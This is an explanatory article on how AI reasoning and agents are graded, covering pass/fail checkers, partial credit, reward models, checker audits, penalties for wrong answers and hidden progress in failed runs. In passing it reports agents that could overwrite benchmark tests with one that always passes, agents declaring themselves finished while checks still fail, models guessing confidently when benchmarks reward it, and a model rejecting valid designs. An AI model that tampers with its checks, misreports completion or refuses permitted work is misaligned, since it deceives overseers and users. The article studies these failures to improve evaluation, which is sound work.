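# Pass/fail grading of AI reasoning and its alternatives: partial credit, step-by-step grading and dialogue

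## What a grade of AI reasoning measures and who uses it

An evaluation gives an AI system a task and grades its output by a fixed procedure. For reasoning tasks such as mathematics, programming or data analysis, the grade is usually pass/fail, recorded as 1 if the final result meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. Researchers also call this binary outcome grading. The systems tested are mostly large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many now work as agents, which run code, open files and call other software over many steps before they finish.

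### Result, parts and trace

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt (everything the system wrote and did) from its outcome (the resulting state). For example, a flight-booking agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

A grader can check only the final result, count how many parts of the task the system completed, or read the reasoning trace, which is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Grades of the result and the trace can disagree, so Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured them separately in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and their trace error is the share of correctly answered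 problems whose trace contains at least one wrong step. They also caution that a written trace may not match the computation inside the model, so a grade of the trace applies only to the text.

In an invented example, a company gives a model a file of sales records and asks how much a price cut raises sales, with a 95% confidence interval (a range showing how uncertain the estimate is). The work has five parts, and two attempts at it have errors in different parts.

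| Part | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Load the file | fails | correct |
| Clean the records | not reached | correct |
| Fit a statistical model | not reached | correct |
| Compute the interval | not reached | correct |
| Report the interval | not reached | wrong interval |
| Pass/fail grade | 0 | 0 |
| Share of parts correct | 0 | 0.8 |

Attempt A never opens the file. Attempt B computes the right interval but copies a different one into its report. A pass/fail grade based on the reported interval is 0 for both.

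Partial credit is a score between 0 and 1 for the share of a task's separately checked parts, called checkpoints, that the system did correctly. Checkpoints that matter more can have larger weights. With equal weights, attempt A gets 0 and attempt B gets 0.8. The mean partial-credit score for the two attempts is 0.4, and the full-pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every requirement, is 0.

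Whether pass/fail or partial credit is more useful depends on who uses the grade. A manager who sets prices using B's report is misled even though four of its parts are good, but an engineer deciding what to fix can learn a lot from those parts. Anthropic favors partial credit for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately.

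### The instruments

A checker is the program, reference answer or test suite that decides pass or fail. For the school mathematics problems that Uesato and colleagues used, every answer is an integer, so the checker only has to compare two strings of characters. For SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects, the checker runs the project's own tests, and a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Checkers sometimes accept a wrong result (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false fail).

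A new question often has no reference answer to check a solution against. An outcome reward model (ORM) can be used instead. It reads a whole solution and estimates the probability that it is correct. The idea comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from one language model, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. On test problems they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the second model scored highest, which improved results about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. They also noted a weakness in the labels, which is that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and still count as correct.

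Cobbe and colleagues called their model a verifier, a word that many papers also use for a checker. The name ORM dates from a year later, when Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome-supervised reward models (ORMs) with process-supervised ones. ORMs are still in use. *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (2026) describes one that receives a question and a candidate database query, and scores the query by the model's probability of answering "Yes".

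A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. It is trained on step labels, which are judgments of whether one step of a trace is correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe two kinds of score. Some PRMs score whether the step is correct, while others estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer, which researchers measure with rollouts, sampled continuations of the solution from that point to its end. These scores can differ when a step is valid but doesn't help reach the answer. On Attempt B, a good PRM that scores correctness would give high scores to the steps before the report and a low score to the report itself. Scoring each step does not necessarily make a PRM better at evaluating whole solutions, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time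 Scaling*, found no general advantage over ORMs across 14 subject areas.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, by which a person or a model grades a response. The practice comes from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, require a rubric's criteria to be explicit, organised, independent of one another and separately checkable. The finest-grained rubrics consist of yes/no questions, each graded pass/fail. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the usual formula for the score, the sum of w_k × v_k, where v_k is the verdict on criterion k, either 0 or 1, and the weights w_k sum to 1. If "reports the correct interval" has weight 0.6, "states the confidence level" 0.3 and "says how many records it dropped" 0.1, a response that meets only the last two criteria gets 0.4. The grader is often a language model, called a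 model grader here and an LLM judge in much of the literature. Rubrics can cover the trace as well as the result.

Multi-turn evaluation tests a system over a conversation instead of a single question. Early versions gave a model a conversation written by people and graded one reply, according to *SimulatorArena* (2025). Later versions sent several messages, but these were fixed in advance and could not respond to what the model wrote. Many recent tests use a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side. In the sales task, the simulated user might supply the confidence level only if the model asks.

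This changes how the test runs more than how it is scored. A checker can still compare the final interval with the reference, and a rubric can grade the questions the model asked along the way. But *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) notes that conversations branch, which makes a right answer hard to define and has pushed existing benchmarks towards model graders of uncertain reliability.

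### What an ORM's number means

A score of 0.3 from an ORM is an estimated 30% chance that the solution is right, though it looks like partial credit. An ORM that detects the wrong interval in Attempt B should output a number near 0, even though four fifths of the work is sound.

The reason lies in the training. Each solution carries a label y, which is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the ORM outputs a number r between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

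loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Suppose an ORM cannot distinguish between 100 solutions, 30 of which are right. It has to give them all the same score r, so the average loss is −[0.3 log r + 0.7 log(1 − r)], which is smallest at r = 0.3. Each solution was labeled 1 or 0, so the 0.3 reflects the model's uncertainty about which label applies, not how complete or correct any solution is.

ORMs also produce scores partway through a solution, and these can be misread in the same way. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier makes a prediction after every token. A score of 0.3 at the halfway point is still a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct, and it can fall as the solution continues.

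How far to trust the forecast has to be tested. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the solutions it scores at 0.3 are right. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) tested a model's ratings of solutions before and after training it to rate them. Before training, about half the answers were correct whatever rating the model gave, so the ratings carried almost no information. After training, the ratings tracked the real share of correct answers much more closely. However, training does not guarantee calibration. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that leading PRMs' scores are often too optimistic when read as chances of success, especially for weaker models and harder, unfamiliar problems.

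Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes papers that use the term ORM loosely, for a model trained on pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, to prefer the right one. The textbook classes this as a preference model. Its raw scores rank solutions but are not probabilities, so a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance that the solution is right.

### Reporting, selecting and training

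The most familiar use of a grade is to report what a model can do. Developers publish full-pass rates on shared benchmarks, and companies that build products on these models keep private test sets. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate so there is room to improve, from regression tests, whose pass rate should stay near 100% so that a drop signals that something has broken. When a new model comes out, a team with such tests can decide in days whether to switch, while a team without them may need weeks of manual testing.

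Developers can also use grades to choose among sampled solutions. In best-of-N selection, they sample N solutions and keep the one a reward model scores highest. Park and colleagues observe that only the order of the scores matters for this, so an overconfident reward model can still choose well. In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Developers can also use the score to decide when a system should give no answer. Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of problems where the best solution scored lowest, and the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

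Developers also use grades to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, each attempt receives a grade as its reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the use of a checker's pass/fail grade as the reward to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. Another use is to filter the examples a model learns from, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists separately as data selection.

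A grade that serves one of these purposes may be poor for another. A small, constant bias hardly matters when the grade is only used to pick the best of 16 solutions, but it makes a published score inaccurate. Grading errors matter most in training, because training reinforces whatever earns a high grade, including solutions that score well only because of a grading error.

### Why developers like pass/fail grades

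*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains that a program can return a pass/fail verdict almost instantly and at almost no cost, without running a second model. Pass/fail grading also requires little human labeling. Uesato and colleagues counted one to four tokens of human-supplied text per question for training on final answers, compared with hundreds for training on worked solutions, and the two approaches ended with similar final-answer error.

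A deterministic checker also gives the same result the same grade every time, whoever runs it, so two laboratories that use the same tasks, tests and settings can compare their models directly. A full-pass rate also needs little explanation. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. To interpret a rise in mean rubric score from 0.61 to 0.68, a reader would need to know about the weights and the grader. Pass/fail grades are also easy to combine. If an agent passes a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, it passes three times in a row about 42% of the time.

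A fixed rule is attractive for training because it gives a model less to exploit than a learned judge does. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave this reason in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It required some mathematics answers in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could check them, and it ran programming answers against test cases. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes such rewards as inexpensive, interpretable and less open to gaming. However, a model can also exploit gaps in a hand-written rule.

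All of this applies only where a checker can exist. Uesato and colleagues recommend grading by outcome when a reliable and complete measure of the outcome is available, and few people would claim to have such a measure for a legal memo or a piece of advice. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to make tasks checkable if at all possible, and says that most of its own examples were chosen partly because they could be checked. When many researchers in a field share this preference, published work leans towards mathematics and code, where answers are easiest to check.

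## Building a pass/fail check and measuring its errors

Building a good checker is hard, even for tasks where one is possible. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist to ten widely used tests of AI agents and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven of the ten had flawed outcome checks, so a pass or fail did not reliably show whether the agent had done the task. Such flaws can arise at any step, from wording the end condition to comparing the result with the reference.

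### The end condition

The end condition is whatever must be true after a successful attempt. In the sales task, it could require both ends of the reported interval to be within 0.1 percentage points of those of a reference interval, say 4.0% to 7.2%. This only works if the task also names the statistical model to fit. Otherwise two competent analysts could report different intervals, and the checker would fail one of them.

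A loose end condition passes bad attempts. In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the agent passes these if the database is unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing meets this condition, and so passes 38% of the airline tasks. A better condition would also require the agent to tell the customer that the change is impossible.

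Other tasks have end conditions that nobody can meet. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, includes a task about the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery data. Zhu and colleagues suggest writing a program that solves each task automatically, which would reveal such cases before any model is tested.

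### Extracting and comparing the answer

Next, the checker has to find the answer in the response. Many checkers look for a pattern, such as the text after "Answer:", and fail a model that puts the right number somewhere else. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unstated format assumptions lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Task writers can fix this by stating the format in the task, and a model that then ignores it has really failed.

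The checker then has to determine whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. A model could report the sales interval as "4.0% to 7.2%", "0.040–0.072" or "5.6%, plus or minus 1.6 points", and all three are right. The main methods differ in which of these forms they accept and what errors they tend to make.

| Method | How it decides | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
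| Exact matching | Same characters as the reference | A lucky guess at a short answer | The right value in another notation |
| Rule-based equivalence | Converts both answers to values and compares them within a tolerance | A wrong value inside a wide tolerance | A notation the rules don't cover |
| Model that checks equality | A language model compares the two answers | An empty or vague reply | A correct answer in an unusual form |
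| Unit tests | Runs submitted code on chosen inputs | A bug on inputs that nobody tried | Correct code that differs from the reference in an irrelevant detail |
| End-state comparison | Compares files or records with the expected ones | No action on an impossible task | A valid outcome missing from the reference |

Exact matching is enough for integer answers like those in Uesato and colleagues' school problems. Some benchmarks loosen it by accepting any response that contains the reference answer, so a response that lists every possible answer would pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this trick could inflate τ-bench scores by 40%.

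For free-form answers, the best checker is a model that judges whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology behind a widely used index of language models, uses one for the 1,000 open-answer questions of HLE-Diamond, while its terminal tasks rely on test suites. But the checker can be wrong. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, some tasks have "N/A" as the reference answer, and the model judge accepted an empty reply as a match. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy and consistency in a pilot first. It also makes sense to use rules for the answers they can parse and a model only for the rest, so that fewer verdicts depend on the model.

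### Tests and end states

For programming tasks, a common minimum requirement is that a test fails on the original code and passes with the reference fix. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that this only shows that the test distinguishes those two versions. A third version may pass the test and still be wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified. A fix to Django, a framework for building websites, had to hand a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only one password, which was already text. Twenty-five AI-written patches passed even though they didn't convert other values, such as whole numbers, to text.

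Random inputs can find some of these gaps, but only if the inputs vary in the right ways. KernelBench, which tests code written for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its random inputs but never their shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Tests can also be too strict. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers judged correct. Of these, 45 differed from the developers' own fix, some by changing a different part of the program. A test that checks for the developers' exact error message could reject patches like these, so tests should check the behaviour that the task specifies.

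When an agent's job is to change something, such as a booking, the checker can compare the final state with the expected one. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the checker reduces the whole airline database to a short fingerprint and compares it with that of the correct result, according to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026). This detects unwanted side effects anywhere in the database, but it also fails agents for harmless differences. The same audit found a worse problem in MedAgentBench, a test built around medical records. One of its tools reports that it has written to a record when it hasn't, and the grader counts that report as evidence that the agent did its job.

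The agent must also be unable to alter the checker. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. It could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any task. Wu and colleagues recommend logging which tests ran and how each ended, so that a skipped test or a crash is not mistaken for a pass.

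### Auditing the verdicts

The people who build a checker should read a random sample of its verdicts, however carefully they wrote it. The sample needs both passes and fails, because reading only passes would miss all the false fails, and vice versa.

Yu and colleagues audited 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. All the patches had passed the original tests, and the team re-ran them against stronger tests built in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for lines of code that the fix affected but the existing tests never ran. Then a model wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and further tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

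The new tests may also have rejected good patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks where the new tests required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected these tests before computing the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%, so most of the effect does not depend on the corrections. The 53 tasks are 10.6% of the 500. Yu and colleagues call this a false-negative rate, but the share of correct patches that the tests would wrongly reject could be quite different. They also classified 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

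The number of errors found also depends on how thorough the audit is. An earlier project, UTBoost, added tests to the same benchmark and rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches.

The best recent evidence on false fails comes from Dong and colleagues. They sampled 150 attempts that five computer-use benchmarks had recorded as failures, and two language models reviewed every attempt, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all 74 on which the models gave different verdicts or failure types. Of the 150 fail verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. In one false fail, an agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations that a WebArena task required.

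Error rates differed a lot between the benchmarks, though the samples are small. WebArena's checker wrongly rejected 5 of 23 attempts, while the audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 from WorkArena, which checks records in business software. The WorkArena result is encouraging but far from proof that its checker is reliable. If one in ten of its fail verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time.

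Builders can also try to make a checker fail before using it to grade models. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) did this with checkers for simulated robot tasks. A language model read each task's instructions and checker code, then proposed situations likely to make the checker give a wrong verdict. The researchers' system simulated these situations and compared the checker's verdicts with images of the scene. It found 22 bugs across three benchmarks.

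### Correcting the pass rate

Once an audit has estimated both kinds of error, their effect on a score is simple to calculate:

observed pass rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

In this formula, the false-fail rate is the share of right results that the checker rejects, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong results that it accepts. Suppose system A is right on 60% of tasks and system B on 58%. The checker never rejects a right result, but it accepts 5% of A's wrong results and 12% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are subtler. A's observed rate is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 62.0%, and B's is 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.12 = 63.0%, so B scores higher even though it is right less often.

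Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

Audits often report different percentages from the ones this formula uses. Yu and colleagues' 19.8% is the share of passing patches that were wrong, but the formula uses the share of wrong patches that passed. If the stronger tests are right, 37.8% of the top agent's attempts were wrong, and 16.6% were wrong but had passed the original tests. That gives a false-pass rate of about 44% (16.6/37.8), much higher than 19.8%.

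The same applies to fails. Dong and colleagues' 10.7% is the share of attempts marked as fails that were correct. If a system had a recorded pass rate of 60% and no false passes, counting those attempts as passes would add 4.3 points (10.7% of the remaining 40%), for a true rate of 64.3%. The false-fail rate, which is the share of correct attempts marked as fails, would be 4.3 / 64.3, or about 7%.

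The correction is also sensitive to errors in the audit. If an audit put B's false-pass rate at 8% instead of 12%, B's corrected rate would be 59.8%, almost level with A's. Applying a single estimated rate to every system is also risky. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) analysed the re-checked SWE-bench Verified patches and found that the share of passes rejected by the stronger tests ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across the 30 agents, more variation than chance would produce. Anyone comparing two systems with close scores should therefore audit both.

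### What "I don't know" should score

A model can also decline to answer, and a pass/fail checker normally scores this 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so under this rule a guess never scores lower than declining to answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Developers tune and choose models by their benchmark scores. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when uncertain and the other always guesses, the one that guesses scores higher. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding separate tests for false statements will not be enough while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

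They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and then scoring a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 points and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which is a slip.) In a later version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

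Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on 100 questions, one model gets 60 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30, while another gets 65 right and 35 wrong. The second model has higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first scores 60 − 30 = 30 and the second scores 65 − 105 = −40.

One objection is that the penalty is arbitrary, since a wrong answer about an elevator's weight limit does more harm than a wrong guess at what an acronym stands for. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm depends on the situation, but argue that stating the rule in the question makes the test fair even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Artificial Analysis instead scores accuracy and hallucination separately on its knowledge test, but it still has to weight them in its overall index, where accuracy counts for 10% and hallucination for 5%.

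In practice, models may not respond to a stated penalty at all. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that wrong answers to mathematics, medical and science questions would lose between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

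Training has a stronger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, it answered 11.4% of problems wrongly. A penalty of 10 reduced this to 2.75%, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers less, to 6.25%, but the model answered 87.6% of problems correctly. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 was too high, and the model learned to abstain on everything.

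Some newer models are good at declining impossible problems without being told of any penalty. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which described beams or spinning disks loaded past the point of collapse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 valid ones. The older Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main test, but on a new set of designs it identified every impossible one when asked only whether the design was feasible. It could recognise impossible designs but often didn't reject them when giving a full answer. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, but also 18 of 38 valid designs. A test of abstention therefore needs answerable questions too, because otherwise a model that refuses everything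 would get a perfect score.

Whether to tell the model about the penalty depends on the purpose of the test. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products that answer questions from a set of documents. It applied a penalty of 4 points without telling the products, because it aimed to measure how they behave as sold. Telling the model about the penalty tests whether it can adjust to it. Either way, a penalty makes each false fail take away more points. With a penalty of 3, rejecting a right answer changes its score from 1 to −3, a loss of 4 points instead of 1. A benchmark that adds penalties therefore needs a more accurate checker.

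## What pass/fail scores hide

Even a perfect checker records only whether each attempt passed or failed. This loses little information on a short arithmetic question, but on a task with twenty steps it discards most of the evidence about how well the system worked. That loss affects how fast systems seem to improve and which of them looks best, and it can leave a model in training with nothing to learn from.

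### Why steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

Suppose a task needs k steps and a system does each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The system passes only if every step is right, so its pass rate is p^k. The table shows this rate for k = 20, next to the mean partial-credit score under two assumptions. In the first, the system attempts all 20 steps even after a mistake. In the second, the run ends at the first mistake, and the system gets credit only for the earlier steps.

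| Chance of getting each step right | Pass rate | Mean score if it attempts every step | Mean score if the first mistake ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 81.8% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The error rate per step halves twice between the first row and the third, from 20% to 10% to 5%. The pass rate starts near zero and then climbs quickly, reaching 50% only when p is about 0.966. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. A system with p = 0.80 has a 56% chance of passing none of 50 such tasks, so it could easily seem to have no ability.

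The pass rate is therefore a poor guide to how far a system is from being able to do the whole task.

Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on software, computer-use and science tasks. Where they had labels for every step, a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. One reason, according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), is that agents repeat their earlier mistakes. Its manual analysis found signs of this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping), though judging which steps are wrong in such tasks is subjective.

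Clustered mistakes raise the pass rate if the average accuracy per step stays the same. With 20 steps that are each right 90% of the time, 12.2% of runs pass if the mistakes are independent, but 90% pass if the mistakes all fall in the same tenth of runs. Agents can also recover from mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Software agents recovered more often because they got rich feedback from their environment.

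In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the final failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared the independence formula with results from ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, which ranged from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. They treated "long" tasks as about four times the length of short ones, so the expected pass rate was the short-task rate to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on long ones, but it passed only 22.2%. They conclude that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts.

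Their full results do not support this as a general rule. Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicted, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model passed 62.6% of these tasks, compared with the predicted 29.5%. Human working time is also a rough measure of the number of steps, since some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes take an agent only four to eight tool calls. The formula is best used as a baseline, and a large departure from it is a reason to look at the runs.

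### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is central to a long argument about how AI systems improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In a well-known example, three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). If dangerous abilities can appear this way too, developers may get no warning from smaller models.

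In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from the choice of score. Their model starts from the loss per token, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and assumes that it falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−loss(N)), which also rises smoothly. If all T tokens in an answer must be right, accuracy is about exp(−T × loss(N)). This is the same p^k effect, with tokens as the steps. The expected number of wrong tokens is about T × (1 − exp(−loss(N))), which changes much more gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but they found the approximation matched the shape of the published jumps.

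Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family by scoring the same arithmetic outputs in two ways. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger. Token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an output into the right answer, improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above zero on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scores, exact string match and a multiple-choice score of 1 or 0. They also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing the score.

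One objection is that the smoother score may not measure the ability being tested. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 is only one edit away from the correct sum but is off by 7,000. A smooth curve of edit distance could therefore show models learning to write numbers that look right before they can add.

There is also evidence that graded scores can jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell below a threshold, whether or not the score was continuous. Berti and colleagues report that these jumps remained on two multiple-choice exams when the score was the probability the model assigned to the right option. But they also describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of thousands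 of public models, in which none of 12 benchmarks showed a sharp jump.

A third explanation comes from Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, varying the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly couldn't. The share in the successful group grew gradually with model size. A curve drawn from one model per size can still jump, because one point may come from the failing group and the next from the successful one.

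Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They found the same pattern after resetting the final layers of a small language model 80 times and retraining it on a mixture that included exam questions. These models were small, and nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model to check for the same pattern.

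A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. That fits the evidence. A jump in a pass rate is weak evidence that the model's ability jumped, because the chance of getting all k steps right, p^k, can rise sharply while the accuracy on each step, p, rises smoothly. But a smooth curve under another score is also weak evidence of gradual improvement unless that score measures the ability people care about. Reporting a graded score alongside the pass rate makes sense, as does training more than one model per size where the budget allows.

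### How much work a failed attempt can contain

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark with the most detailed evidence on the progress that pass/fail scores hide. It has 46 tasks that agents do by typing commands, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a robot's mapping software. A program checks several parts of each task and computes a weighted average between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues count a score of at least 0.95 as a pass.

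Seventeen models each attempted every task once, for 782 runs. Only 50 runs (6.4%) passed, and 241 (30.8%) scored below 0.05, which means they made almost no progress. The other 491 (62.8%) fell in between, and a pass/fail score would record them as failures, just like the 241. Of those 491 runs, 90 were near-misses, with scores from 0.75 up to 0.95, nearly twice the number of passes.

Pass/fail grading also produced large ties. Ten of the 17 models had no run with a perfect score of 1, and two passed nothing even at the 0.95 threshold. The table shows how much tied models could differ.

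| Model | Tasks passed at 0.95, out of 46 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 0.51 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both had a pass rate of zero, but Kimi K2.6 had five near-misses, the best scoring 0.94. Pass rate and mean score ranked all 17 models in a similar but not identical order, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order).

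Some differences in mean score are too small to interpret. GLM 5.2 is only 0.05 ahead of GPT-5.4, and each mean has a standard error of about 0.04 if scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is plausible for scores this spread out. The gap between Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 is better evidence of a real difference.

Scores also depend on the time limit, so they measure speed as well as skill. Each run had 90 minutes, and 518 of the 660 failures that Li and colleagues classified by cause ran out of time. The timed-out runs had an average score between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, so most were not about to finish. But a slow, careful model might do much better with three hours. The limit may not have applied equally to all models, because the paper lists an average of 176 minutes per task for one model, Hy3.

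Partial credit also reveals agents that stop too early. In 14 runs, an agent scored at least 0.75 but declared itself finished while some checks still failed. Seven models did this on the same legal task, with about 20 minutes left. A developer might fix this by making the agent recheck its work, but that wouldn't help an agent that got stuck at the start.

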